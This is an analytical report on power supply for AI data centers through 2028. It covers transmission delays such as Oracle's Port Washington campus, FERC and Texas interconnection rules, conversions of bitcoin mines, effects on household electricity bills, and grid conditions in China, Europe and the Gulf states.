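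There is also a dispute over who pays for grid upgrades. In PJM, the cost of upgrades in a utility's local plan generally falls on all the customers in that utility's zone. In comments to FERC, the organization Buckeye said that about 10 GW of load growth in Dominion's part of PJM, driven largely by data centers, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment. If the data centers don't arrive, or use less power than promised, other customers still have to pay for the lines.

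Utilities therefore ask for long contracts and financial guarantees, which can hold up even a very large company. We Energies, the utility for Oracle's planned campus in Port Washington, Wisconsin, requires large customers to have a credit rating of at least A−. Oracle's is BBB−, so it has to provide collateral, reportedly more than $7 billion, and Oracle has disclosed that the letters of credit could cost it over $100 million a year. Oracle is challenging the rule, but the utility told investors in July that the project was still on schedule, according to Wisconsin Watch's *We Energies says Oracle dispute won't derail Port Washington data center* (2026).

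The utility usually waits for a signed agreement before spending heavily on equipment and construction, because it doesn't want to own a substation that nobody needs. A dispute over collateral can therefore delay every later step. A utility could save time by ordering transformers before the customer signs, but someone has to accept the risk of paying for them if the project fails.

Finally, the site has to show that it can operate safely. SPP requires large customers to report their power use in real time, to let the operator disconnect them remotely, and normally to change their load by no more than 20 MW per minute. At that rate, a 1 GW data center would take 50 minutes to go from zero to full power. Power draw during AI training swings much faster than that, so a grid-connected site needs the same smoothing equipment as an isolated one.

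Grid operators also worry about data centers that disconnect without warning. On July 22, a routine disturbance on PJM's transmission system caused data centers drawing nearly 3.9 GW to switch to their own generators, the largest such event in PJM's history, according to PJM (2026). Losing that much demand at once affected voltage and frequency across the eastern US grid, though PJM managed it safely. On November 16, PJM asked FERC to approve rules requiring data centers to stay connected through such disturbances. To comply, developers may have to change their backup power systems' settings or the equipment itself.

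### Oracle's campus in Wisconsin

The developer Vantage is building the Port Washington campus, also called Project Lighthouse, for Oracle as part of OpenAI's Stargate program. The campus needs 1.3 GW of site power for about 902 MW of IT equipment, a ratio of 1.44, which is near the top of the range Epoch AI uses for peak PUE. Oracle had promised to deliver the computing to its customer in the second half of 2027.

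The campus depends on a new high-voltage line that the American Transmission Company (ATC) can't start building until Wisconsin's Public Service Commission approves it. ATC planned to build the line from December 2026 to the end of 2027. The commission accepted its application as complete in December 2025, which started the countdown to the legal deadline for a decision. ATC then added or refiled 564 documents, including new route options and temporary bypass lines, as Wallstreetcn reports.

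On August 6, Wisconsin's commissioners voted to revoke their acceptance of ATC's application for a power line serving the Port Washington data center (Tomich, 2026, *Wisconsin tells $1.4B data center power line to start over*). They called the application a moving target (Schulz, 2026, *Regulators Force Do-Over For $1.7 Billion Data Center Power Line Plan*). ATC filed a revised application in mid-September (Kiefer, 2026, *ATC restarts push for grid upgrades serving Port Washington data center*), and the review started over.

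Wisconsin law gives the commission 30 days to decide whether an application is complete and 180 days to rule on it, which the commission can extend by another 180. ATC must then give six months' notice before it starts work. The table assumes that the commission accepted the new application by its October 19 deadline and that construction takes a year, as in ATC's original plan.

| Step | Ruling in 180 days | Ruling after about 356 days |
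|---|---|---|
| Commission accepts the application | October 2026 | October 2026 |
| Commission approves the line | April 2027 | October 2027 |
| Notice period ends | October 2027 | April 2028 |
| ATC finishes the line | October 2028 | April 2029 |

The final dates match those from Aterio, a data center research firm, which expects full power in October 2028 in its base case and April 2029 in its delayed case. Its best case is August 2028, which it considers unlikely. Aterio also found that the commission had extended every comparable review, and that lines of this voltage took 355 to 358 days from acceptance to decision, so April 2029 is a better central estimate than October 2028.

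About 310 MW of the campus could be available earlier, in late 2027, according to *Why Oracle's 1.3GW Project Lighthouse may not see full power until 2029* (Udinmwen, 2026), though Aterio's delayed case puts the first power in June 2028. A forecast for the end of 2028 should probably count about a quarter of the site's announced capacity. A forecast based on construction progress would count all of it, because builders have already topped out two of the buildings.

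The delay costs far more than the line. ATC's estimate for the line has risen from $1.3–1.7 billion to $2.48–2.72 billion, which includes about $1.1 billion that Oracle has agreed to pay for equipment to steady the voltage. Even the higher figure is about 3–5% of the cost of the campus at Huang's $60 billion per gigawatt. Goldman Sachs estimates that a large cloud company needs about $11.6 billion of AI revenue a year per gigawatt to earn a 15% return. For 902 MW that is about $870 million a month, so a three-month delay to the full campus would postpone as much revenue as the line costs. Oracle would pay more to finish sooner, but that would not shorten the legal review.

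### Permits and local opposition

Landowners in southeast Wisconsin organized against the line before the commission's vote, but the commissioners gave a procedural reason for restarting the review. Their chair, Summer Strand, said the number and scale of the changes had made it harder for the public and other parties to take part. Opposition matters here mainly because landowners who are following a case closely have a good argument for starting over if the developer changes the route halfway through.

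The campus could eventually need 3.5 GW, while Wisconsin's largest existing customer uses less than 0.1 GW, according to figures cited by Tom Content of the Citizens Utility Board, a consumer group.

Lighthouse, in Wisconsin, is the second of Oracle's five main campuses with a recognized risk of delay. Oracle's Jupiter project in New Mexico had already declared force majeure, an event outside a company's control that excuses it from a contract. After that announcement, Goldman Sachs analyst Sean Johnstone warned that permits, redesigned power plans, community opposition and limited local infrastructure were threatening construction schedules.

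One company's two campuses are too few to estimate a national delay rate. Bryant found that half of the large projects announced for 2026 hadn't broken ground by October. That finding covers many more sites, but projects can also stall because they lack financing, a tenant or equipment, so attributing all of those delays to local opposition would exaggerate its effect.

### New federal rules

In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider standard procedures for connecting large customers. FERC responded on June 18, 2026, with separate orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates. Husch Blackwell's *FERC Issues Show Cause Orders to All Six RTOs/ISOs* lists them as PJM, MISO, SPP and the operators for New York, New England and California.

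FERC suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer that needs at least 50 MW at one site and connects at more than 69,000 volts. It gave PJM 60 days to defend its existing rules or explain how it would fix them. FERC wanted clear application and study procedures, a standard contract to protect other customers from upgrade costs, services for customers willing to limit their grid use, and terms for power plants built near large customers.

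The orders did not change any tariffs, according to Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. FERC commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act, "not as a threat, but as a statement of duty" (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

Grid operators filed their main proposals with FERC on November 16. PJM wants to study new customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review. According to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, other operators focused on flexible customers, rules for data centers that bring their own capacity, and more transparent upgrade costs. In *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, Patel (2026) counted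 five operators that proposed sweeping changes.

PJM's plan would let engineers see when a plant and a data center can share upgrades, but critics think it would make matters worse. In *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, written for a group that represents corporate electricity buyers, Miller (2026) calls it a "mega queue" that would slow connections for both plants and customers. That worry is reasonable, because data centers that now deal with their utility would depend on a PJM process that has taken power plants five years. A reliable one-year study would still be an improvement for many.

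In October, MISO proposed a faster but narrower option, a 120-day study for customers above 200 MW that are paired with new generation in the same zone, which is usually a state (Howland 2026, *MISO proposes fast-track large load, generation study process*). The customer would still need a new power plant, and a new gas turbine ordered today won't arrive in time for 2028.

None of these study reforms can add much by the end of 2028. If FERC approved PJM's plan early next year and a review began at once, the results would come in 2028, and equipment would still have to be ordered. FERC has also told PJM to avoid disrupting existing agreements and to allow time for agreements that are close to completion. Most data centers that open by 2028 will therefore connect under the old rules.

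### Connecting before the upgrades are ready

Service that the operator can interrupt could help sooner. In June FERC approved a service that lets large customers in SPP use the grid when it has room (Howland 2026, *FERC approves SPP non-firm, large-load transmission service*). Customers can use it for up to seven years while they arrange firm supply or wait for upgrades, and SPP can cut them off when conditions are tight. The Duke study assumed a similar arrangement, so this service could let data centers connect using some of that theoretical headroom.

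SPP also has a quicker process for power plants that serve only one large customer and are no more than two substations away from that customer. The short distance limits how much of the grid engineers have to study.

PJM is further behind. FERC has required it to offer an interim, interruptible service to data centers that share a connection with a power plant. PJM is considering a similar service for other large customers, but in July it told FERC that the timing was still under review.

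PJM also tried to require new data centers that lacked matching generation to cut their power use before other customers. FERC rejected most of that plan in October, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*. A federal solution is limited because FERC oversees interstate transmission and wholesale markets, while states regulate retail service and decide most questions about where lines can go. Federal rules could have given Oracle a quicker load study in Wisconsin, but ATC would still have needed the state's approval for its line.

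### Texas

ERCOT isn't among the six operators because its grid has few links to other states, so Texas sets most of its rules. Senate Bill 6, the 2025 law that lets ERCOT cut large customers' power in emergencies, also sets conditions for connecting new customers of 75 MW or more. They must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that they control the site, and disclose any similar request elsewhere in the state that could lead them to change or withdraw this one.

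The disclosure rule is probably more useful than the fee, which, like SPP's deposits, is small compared with the cost of a data center. But the rule covers only requests within Texas, so a developer considering sites in Texas and Ohio can still appear in both states' forecasts.

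## Power taken from other users

A data center developer that can't wait for a new connection can take over another customer's by buying a site along with its right to draw power. The country's total power supply stays the same, so some other user gives up its share or pays more to keep it. High prices can also push a factory to use less, and in an emergency, the grid operator follows rules on whose supply to cut.

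### Bitcoin mines

Bitcoin miners run warehouses of specialized computers that compete to earn new coins. Their profits depend on cheap electricity, so many secured large grid connections years ago. Morgan Stanley estimated in November 2025 that US mining sites above 100 MW with complete grid agreements had about 20 GW of potential capacity, and that 10–15 GW of it could supply AI, according to Wallstreetcn's *Concerns Behind the AI Boom* (2025).

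Miners can't be using all of that 20 GW. *Bitcoin Miners Have Signed $114bn of AI Leases* (Bizouati-Kennedy, 2026) reports that the world's bitcoin network ran at about 903 exahashes (billion billion calculations) per second in August. Modern machines need about 17 MW per exahash per second, so a network made up only of them would draw around 15 GW. Older machines need more, but US miners own only part of the network, so much of the 20 GW must be connection rights that miners haven't used yet. A data center that uses one of these connections gets power sooner, but it adds as much load to the grid as one with a new connection.

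Bitcoin miners have a strong reason to sell or lease their sites. When bitcoin was near $104,000, a megawatt of modern machines earned $1.0–1.6 million a year before costs, while TeraWulf's AI contracts implied $1.85 million, according to CryptoSlate's *70% of top Bitcoin miners are already using AI income*. At the December 3 price of about $56,000, and with the network at its August size, the same megawatt earns about $0.7–1.0 million. TeraWulf's lease to Anthropic, signed in July, is worth about $19 billion over 20 years for 401 MW, or $2.4 million per megawatt each year.

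A cryptocurrency mine comes with land, a power contract and staff who know how to run large electrical loads. Much of the rest needs rebuilding. Miners can tolerate interruptions, but AI tenants typically want power 99.99% of the time, which allows 53 minutes of downtime a year. The buildings therefore need backup power, steadier voltage, advanced cooling and redundant fiber connections.

Converting mines to AI data centers also makes the grid less flexible. Miners switch off when prices spike, so a 100 MW mine may draw almost nothing at the peak hour, while the AI data center that replaces it will draw close to its maximum. The region therefore needs more firm capacity, even though the site's connection stays the same size.

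Converting an existing mine costs about $3–4 million per megawatt, compared with $10–12 million for building from scratch, according to the investment firm VanEck's figures in Bizouati-Kennedy. The saving of $6–9 million is modest next to the $60 million per megawatt that Nvidia's Jensen Huang gives for a whole AI data center. Speed is worth more. But three of the four large leases that miners announced this summer involve substantial new construction, and their schedules aren't especially fast:

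- TeraWulf expects to deliver its first capacity to Anthropic in the second half of 2027 and the rest in early 2028.
- Core Scientific expects to deliver about half of its 530 MW for AMD in 2027 and the rest by the end of 2028.
- CleanSpark's lease in Georgia starts in the fourth quarter of 2027.
- Bitdeer plans a first phase by the end of 2026, but its site is in Norway.

Former bitcoin miners had signed more than 20 AI deals covering about 7.5 GW by late July, according to a count by the research firm Bernstein cited in Sandmark's *Three Bitcoin Miners Control Two-Thirds of Sector's AI Deals* (2026). The developer AiOnX has since bought a major stake in the miner Genesis Digital Assets to convert its sites, according to Amir's *A top data center provider is spending $500 million* (2026). In early December, Hut 8, Soluna and MARA were rewriting power contracts and buying out tenants to free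 hundreds of megawatts, according to Basis Desk's *Bitcoin Miners Restructure Power and Evict Rigs for AI* (2026). The total is probably around 8 GW by now.

By June, miners had delivered only about 2 GW, roughly a quarter of their leased capacity. They need about $50 billion in the near term to build the rest, according to CryptoSlate's *Wall Street is paying up for Bitcoin miners' AI infrastructure*. If every project finishes on time, AI companies will have about 8 GW at these sites by the end of 2028. If a third of that capacity is delayed into 2029, they will have a little over 5 GW.

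### Smelters and other heavy industry

A smelter uses around 15 MWh of electricity to make a tonne of aluminum. At an illustrative price of $3,000 a tonne, it earns $200 per MWh. An AI data center earns about $2,400 per MWh of site power at October's GPU rental prices, so a developer can easily outbid a smelter. Smelters run day and night, so closing one also frees power at the peak hour, while closing a mine may not.

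There is little left to buy, however. The few smelters still operating in the United States make well under a million tonnes a year, which takes a little over 1 GW. Electric steel furnaces use roughly 3 GW on average, but spread over many mills, most of which use too little power to supply a large AI campus. Governments also want to keep domestic metal production, and a closed smelter rarely reopens.

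Higher prices can cause industrial users to lose power even if they don't sell any of their supply. New data centers raised average industrial prices by an estimated $5.40 per megawatt-hour between 2020 and 2025, according to research by Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine reported in Nordqvist (2026), *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*. That adds about $80 to the cost of a tonne of aluminum. If wholesale prices doubled from $30 to $60 per megawatt-hour, as in the Texas-style model of Crosier and colleagues, the added cost would be $450 a tonne, or 15% of the metal's illustrative price.

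Most customers barely cut their electricity use in the short run when prices rise. Studies typically find that a 10% price increase cuts use by about 1%, according to *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026). *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, estimates that data centers raise US wholesale prices by 6.9% by 2025 and 12.3% by 2028. Wholesale prices in 2028 would then be about 5% higher than if no data centers were added after 2025. If wholesale costs make up half of a typical bill, other customers' bills would rise by about 2.5% and they would use about 0.25% less electricity, which would free around 1 GW.

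### Older servers

Data center owners can also free power for AI by removing their own equipment. The estimate of 70–120 GW for US data centers at the end of 2028 already excludes AI chips that will have been retired by then, so counting their power as new supply would count it twice. But the estimate assumes that ordinary servers, with 26–37 GW of IT capacity, stay in use, so removing some of them would free additional power.

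Those servers last 5.7 years on average, so about a third of them, or 9–13 GW, will need replacing by the end of 2028. If the new machines did the same work with half the power, owners could give roughly 5–7 GW to AI. But Gartner expects electricity use by conventional servers to keep rising slightly, which implies that growing workloads will absorb the savings. A gain of 1–3 GW seems more realistic.

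The halls also need refitting, because many older ones were designed for racks of around 10 kW and a GB200 rack draws about 132 kW. An owner would have to install liquid cooling and heavier wiring, and probably empty the hall first. Refitting is still quicker than waiting five years for a substation.

### Power plants that change customers

A data center can sign a contract with an existing power plant, often a nuclear one, and take its output directly. Morgan Stanley estimated that such deals could supply 5–15 GW by 2028. Reaching 15 GW would take the output of about one in six US reactors, so 5–10 GW is a safer assumption for the next two years.

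These deals add supply only if they restart a closed reactor, pay for an upgrade or keep open a plant that would have shut. Suppose a region has peak demand of 100 GW and 120 GW of plants, and a 1 GW data center takes over an existing 1 GW plant. That leaves 119 GW for the same peak, a reserve margin of 19%. The margin would also be about 19% if the data center had connected to the grid in the ordinary way. The data center may start sooner and need fewer new power lines, but everyone else has to replace the plant.

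Contracts for renewable energy can shift power away from other users less visibly. A company may buy as much solar energy over a year as its data center uses, yet run the data center at night on plants that other customers also need. Golden and Balasubramanian (2026) call this gap between credited and consumed electricity the "timing wedge" and argue that it is the main way AI demand raises prices and weakens reliability for other users.

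### Who loses power in an emergency

When supply runs short, a grid operator tells local utilities how much load to drop, and utilities usually rotate the outages among neighborhoods while protecting places like hospitals. Disconnecting large data centers is a practical alternative. If a household draws 2.5 kW at the peak, disconnecting one 500 MW campus spares 200,000 homes.

Texas's 2025 law takes this approach for new customers, so it may not cover a converted mine that keeps its old connection. FERC rejected most of PJM's similar plan in October, so a data center's place in the cutoff order still depends on its state and its contract.

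If a rule requires data centers to lose power first in a shortage, their developers must either lose computing or supply backup power. Without such a rule, homes and other businesses share the risk of outages that data centers helped cause.

### What data centers have done to electricity bills

*Who Pays for Growth?* (Meeks, Pless and colleagues, 2026) gives the best-known estimate of the effect on households. It links the opening of US data centers from 2010 to 2024 to utilities' prices, investments and regulatory outcomes, and estimates that a data center's arrival raised average retail rates by 2.7% and residential rates by 2.1%. At the July 2026 average of 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour, the residential increase is a little under $4 a month for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours.

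Data centers raised residential power rates by an estimated 5.6% at investor-owned utilities, and the effect was larger in states that have deregulated generation. Electric cooperatives showed no increase, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). Meeks and colleagues also found that utilities invested more and that regulators let them earn a return on a larger total investment. Prices rose less where the new load made better use of existing equipment.

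Rana and colleagues found a smaller effect on residential prices across 42 utilities: $1.70 per megawatt-hour, or about 4% of the total increase from 2020 to 2025. Data centers owned by the big technology companies had no discernible effect, but those that rent space to other businesses raised prices. Netessine was an academic adviser to Amazon until April 2026, though none of the companies discussed in the research funded it.

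Watten and colleagues found the opposite for 2015 to 2024. Comparing prices in states with many and few data centers can mislead, because developers may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap. The researchers therefore needed a factor that drew data centers to a state without directly affecting its electricity prices, and used the length of interstate highways planned there in 1947, after accounting for population and economic output. They estimated that 10% more data center capacity lowered residential prices by about 0.4%, and that the growth in capacity from 2019 to 2024 lowered them by about 6%.

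The highway measure predicts data center growth only weakly. Highways also attracted factories, which could affect prices in ways that population and output don't capture. Watten and colleagues used a test designed for weak predictors, and it still ruled out a price increase. Watten and Blanford work for EPRI, which the power industry funds.

The economics behind their result is sound. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 TWh, so each kilowatt-hour carries 10 cents of fixed cost. A new data center pays $60 million a year toward those costs. The other customers' share falls to 9.7 cents per kilowatt-hour if serving the data center requires $30 million a year of new equipment, and rises to 10.4 cents if it requires $100 million.

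New load has lowered prices where the grid had spare capacity. E&E News' *What AI data centers do — and don't do — to electricity prices* describes a state where large customers absorbed surplus wind power and prices fell. Governing reports that a Georgia Power executive testified that 3,300 MW of new generation for data centers would reduce other customers' bills. Outsiders can't easily check such promises, because many contracts between utilities and technology companies are confidential.

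PJM is the clearest counterexample. Every seller in its capacity auction gets the same price, so if a few gigawatts of new load cause a shortage, customers pay more for all the other capacity too. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) traces part of the jump in capacity prices between 2024/25 and 2025/26 to load growth, mainly from data centers. At the latest price, PJM's capacity costs about $17.7 billion a year. For a customer with constant use, the capacity charge has risen from $1.20 to $13.50 per megawatt-hour in four years.

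The conflicting studies mostly describe years when the grid had more spare capacity than it will have in 2028. Watten and colleagues expect prices to fall only if nothing prevents new construction and one more unit of power, including the capacity needed to keep supply reliable, costs less than the current average. They warn that supply constraints could reverse their result, and PJM already has those constraints. Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, also found that prices rise some time after a data center opens, so studies ending in 2024 may miss part of the effect.

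Forecast increases in household electricity costs on crowded grids are much higher than past averages. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) models 371 announced Texas projects that total 38.9 GW by 2030. In one representative case, they add 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour to household costs, or about $16 a month for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Wholesale prices cause 68% of the increase and transmission charges cause the rest. Letting developers build gas plants near the data centers cuts the increase to 0.92 cents. Fewer projects will probably open by 2028, so the increase should be smaller by then.

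### How much reallocation could supply by 2028

| Source | Power data centers could gain | Relief for the grid at the peak hour |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mines | 5–8 GW | Almost none |
| Smelters and other industry | 0–1 GW | 0–1 GW |
| Ordinary servers | 1–3 GW | 1–3 GW |
| Existing power plants | 5–10 GW | None |
| Customers responding to higher prices | 1 GW | 1 GW |
| Total | 12–23 GW | 2–5 GW |

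Data centers need another 23–73 GW between the end of 2025 and the end of 2028, and power taken from other users could cover a useful part of that. The main benefit is that data centers could connect to the grid sooner. Only 2–5 GW would relieve a regional shortage of power plants, and the estimates for industry and ordinary servers are rough. Some converted cryptocurrency mines were already running by the end of 2025, so their power doesn't count toward the additional need.

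Other customers bear much of the cost of the remainder through higher wholesale and capacity prices. Kay and colleagues estimate that about half of the increase in payments to generators goes to plants that would have run anyway. Cornell researchers estimate that data centers paid 38% of the $8.25 billion in costs for power lines and other grid equipment linked to their growth on four large US grids in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026). Residents paid most of the other $5.13 billion. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers* (2026) reports that lower-income and rural households paid a disproportionate share.

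Technology companies have tried to head off a backlash. Seven of them signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge in March, and more than 300 organizations have now joined. Anthropic says it will pay for the grid upgrades its data centers need and cover consumer price increases tied to them. Upgrades are easy to bill to a company, but the wholesale effect, which is larger in the Texas model, reaches millions of customers through a market price, and their bills don't show how much of it any one company caused.

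About 70% of Americans oppose having a data center near them. In July, New York's governor ordered a one-year pause on new permits for hyperscale data centers above 50 MW. Converting a mine attracts less attention than building on farmland, but a state that stops issuing permits can stop conversions too. Deals that take a nuclear plant away from other customers probably face the most political risk, because a regulator can see exactly which power the public is losing.

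## Grids outside the United States

Estimates of AI site power at the end of 2028 are 79–130 GW worldwide and 44–83 GW in the United States, which leaves 35–47 GW for other countries. If the US shares were the same at the end of 2025, those countries hosted about 11 GW then and would have to supply another 24–36 GW within three years. China will take few of the added chips, since Nvidia excludes data center sales there from its outlook. Most would have to go to Europe, the Gulf and the rest of Asia.

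Energy forecasters expect much less. The IEA expects the United States and China to account for nearly 80% of the growth in data center electricity use to 2030. Applying that share to its world forecast, annual use in all other countries would grow by about 50 TWh between 2025 and 2028, equivalent to an average draw of roughly 6 GW. New AI sites with a maximum draw of 24–36 GW would average 12–19 GW, two to three times as much, if they drew 52% of their maximum, as in the million-chip example.

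Morgan Stanley's forecast is closer to the chip makers'. EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Forecasts 316 GW of Worldwide Data Center IT Capacity* (2026) reports that the bank expects 136 GW at the end of 2026 and 316 GW in 2030. Growth at a constant percentage rate would add about 71 GW over 2027 and 2028 combined, of which 45%, or 32 GW, would be outside the United States. The 32 GW includes China and ordinary servers.

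### China

China's data centers used about 104 TWh in 2024, a quarter of the world total, according to NS Energy's *Energy and AI key findings from the IEA*. The IEA expects them to use 175 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024. Growth at a constant percentage rate between those years would add about 78 TWh from 2025 to 2028, equivalent to an average load of 9 GW.

In China, three years of data center growth would add about as much load as two months of ordinary growth. The IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026) reports that the country's demand reached a record peak of 1,508 GW on July 17, 2025, up 57 GW from the 2024 peak.

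China's power plant capacity also grew 10.9% in the year to the end of October 2026, reaching 4,160 GW, according to official figures in 每日经济新闻's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026). Solar accounted for 186 GW of the roughly 409 GW increase and wind for 118 GW. The other 105 GW came mainly from coal, gas, hydropower and nuclear plants. US developers planned to add 6.3 GW of gas plants in 2026.

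China added 316 GW of solar in 2025, and construction has slowed since. Developers had rushed to finish projects before June 2025, when the government replaced fixed prices with auctions. pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026) gives 368 GW for 2025, probably because it counts the panels' rated output instead of the power they can send to the grid.

A rough estimate of China's reserve margin can leave out wind and solar. The remaining plants have a capacity of 2,120 GW, or about 1,650 GW after applying PJM's average reliability discount of 22%. If peak demand grew by 4.9% in 2026, the IEA's forecast for annual demand growth, it reached about 1,580 GW. The margin is therefore around 5% before counting wind, solar or batteries. China had about 140 GW of batteries and similar storage at the end of 2025, which would add 70 GW at the firm share assumed for US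 batteries.

Even if China has enough power nationally, a data center could face shortages in some provinces. Sichuan rationed electricity to its factories in 2022 after a drought cut hydropower. In Guangdong, each degree above 35°C adds 3–5 GW of demand, so a heat wave two or three degrees hotter than usual strains the province as much as three years of data center growth would strain the whole country.

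Chips limit China's AI buildout much more than power does. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese foundries can't buy EUV chipmaking machines. Chinese chips also need more power for the same work. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend chips, uses about 2.3 times as much power per calculation as Nvidia's GB200 rack.

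At that ratio, matching a million GB200 GPUs takes 5.8 GW of site power instead of 2.5 GW. China adds the extra 3.3 GW of generating capacity in under two weeks, not counting new wind and solar plants. At an illustrative 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the additional electricity costs a little under $1 billion a year, compared with more than $50 billion for the Nvidia equipment that the Chinese chips replace. China has enough power to make up for its chips' inefficiency, provided its factories can make enough of them.

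China also wastes wind and solar power that data centers could use. Wind and solar farms supplied 22% of the country's electricity in 2025, and grid operators turned away 5–6% of what the farms could have produced. That was roughly 120 TWh, about as much as all Chinese data centers used. Much of this power is available only on windy nights or sunny afternoons, far from the big cities, so a new campus couldn't run on it alone.

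### Europe

European companies can buy Nvidia's chips, and Europe as a whole doesn't need many new power plants to run them. The IEA doesn't expect electricity demand in the European Union to return to its 2021 level before 2028. It forecasts that Europe's data centers will add an average of about 2.5 GW between 2025 and 2028, less than 1% of the EU's average load of around 300 GW. Even three times that growth would be manageable if it were spread evenly.

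The drop in demand somewhat overstates Europe's spare capacity, because power plants have also closed. Germany shut its last nuclear reactors in 2023, and Belgium retired two in late 2025. Wind and solar have replaced much of the lost energy, but gas plants still have to cover dark, windless weeks in winter.

The main difficulty is that developers want to build in a few cities where the power lines have no spare capacity. In Ireland, the extreme case, data centers used 22% of metered electricity in 2024, compared with 4.7% in the United States. The grid operator, EirGrid, has in effect stopped offering new data center connections around Dublin and said it didn't expect to resume before 2028.

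In December 2025 Ireland's energy regulator set the terms for connecting new data centers to the grid. Each must provide generators or batteries, on site or nearby, that can match the demand it requests, and must eventually cover 80% of its annual use with new Irish renewable power. The rule protects other customers, but it sends developers to turbine makers already booked into 2031. Most of Ireland's growth by 2028 will therefore come from data centers that already have contracts and unused capacity.

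For that reason the highest forecasts for Ireland look doubtful. In *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) project that data center demand in Ireland will equal nearly half of the region's generating capacity by 2030. They expect six American companies to use more than 15 TWh a year there, about twice what all Irish data centers used in 2024. They use language models to infer future sites from company reports, policy documents and news, and they assume a growth rate for each company. This method identifies crowded regions fairly well but is poor at predicting how much companies will build there.

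The Netherlands has a shortage of grid capacity that affects far more than data centers. More than 10,000 businesses are waiting for a new or larger connection. Amsterdam first paused data center construction in 2019, and national rules have since confined hyperscale sites to two areas in the north.

TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, now sells contracts that guarantee grid access in only 85% of hours. A customer could lose access for about 1,300 hours a year, compared with the 85 hours of partial cuts in the Duke study. TenneT may not need to cut access for all those hours, but few AI companies would accept such a contract without a large power supply of their own.

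In Germany, developers who want large new grid connections around Frankfurt, the country's main data center hub, face waits into the 2030s. They compete with battery developers, who have applied for more than 720 GW of connections and have confirmed agreements for at least 78 GW. Grid operators process applications in the order they arrive, which they warn could delay many projects by years. The government planned to hold tenders in 2026 for up to 12 GW of power plants that can run on demand. If these take four years, as a US gas plant does, they would open around 2030.

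London had similar trouble before the AI boom. In 2022, officials told housing developers in three western boroughs that new grid connections might have to wait until 2035, partly because data centers had reserved the capacity. About 140 data center projects have since been proposed across Britain, and they could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Building a tenth of that capacity would raise the peak by up to 11%.

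Britain's system operator, NESO, used to connect projects to the grid in the order they applied. It now favors projects that are ready to build and fit the government's energy plans, and in December 2025 it cut its queue of power plants and storage from over 700 GW to 283 GW. The energy plans specify which kinds of power plant the country needs, so they don't help much in choosing among data centers. The reform should still free engineers and substations for projects that will be built, though few new lines can open by 2028. On Teesside, in northeast England, a data center campus has planning approval, but National Grid was still seeking permission for a nearby 400 kV substation in November, EconoTimes reports.

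France is the best placed of the large European countries. Its electricity demand fell by an average of 1.6% a year from 2018 to 2023 and has recovered only slightly, so it is still about 6% below the 2018 level. Nuclear output in 2025 was the highest since 2019. Hot weather can limit that output because reactors need river or sea water for cooling. During the 2025 heat wave, 17 of the 18 nuclear plants reduced output.

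Better use of existing lines could help across the continent. The IEA estimates that more than 2,500 GW of projects are waiting in connection queues worldwide, including power plants, storage and large customers. Interruptible connections could let 750–900 GW of these projects connect before operators finish new lines. Equipment that lets existing lines carry more power could make room for another 450–700 GW. These are estimates of what is technically possible, and regulators would first have to change the rules.

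### The Gulf states

The Gulf has abundant gas, strong sunshine, public money and governments that want AI data centers. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. The campus includes a 1 GW project for OpenAI, with the first 200 MW due in 2026. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state AI company, set a target of 1.9 GW by 2030.

Supply is growing fast enough for the first of these. Saudi Arabia ordered equipment in March 2025 for two gas plants with a combined 3.6 GW, and a group led by the developer ACWA Power plans 15 GW of solar and wind farms. The Jafurah gas field started up in December 2025 at 450 million cubic feet a day and should reach 2 billion by 2030. A 1 GW site using simple-cycle turbines needs 270 million cubic feet a day, so the increase could supply nearly 6 GW. However, Saudi Arabia mainly wants the gas to replace oil in power generation,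 where oil supplied 37% of its electricity in 2025.

Solar power with batteries works better in the desert than in most of the United States because cloudy weeks are rare. Abu Dhabi's state renewable energy company, Masdar, is building 5.2 GW of panels and 19 GWh of batteries to deliver 1 GW around the clock from 2027. The batteries can supply the full gigawatt for 19 hours. The project will cost about $6 billion, a tenth of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's estimate for a gigawatt data center.

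Chips for the Gulf need US export licenses. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 GB300 GPUs each to Humain and G42, the Abu Dhabi company behind the campus. At 2.7 kW per GPU, each license covers less than 0.1 GW. Since 1 GW would power about 370,000 GPUs, the 5 GW campus depends on Washington approving many more sales.

The war in the region has since made investment decisions harder. The IEA says attacks on data centers in conflict zones have shown that these facilities are critical infrastructure, and that the energy crisis could influence where companies build. A gigawatt campus puts about $60 billion of equipment in one place, within range of missiles and drones. Spreading the equipment over several sites would reduce the loss from any single attack but would require more substations and power lines.

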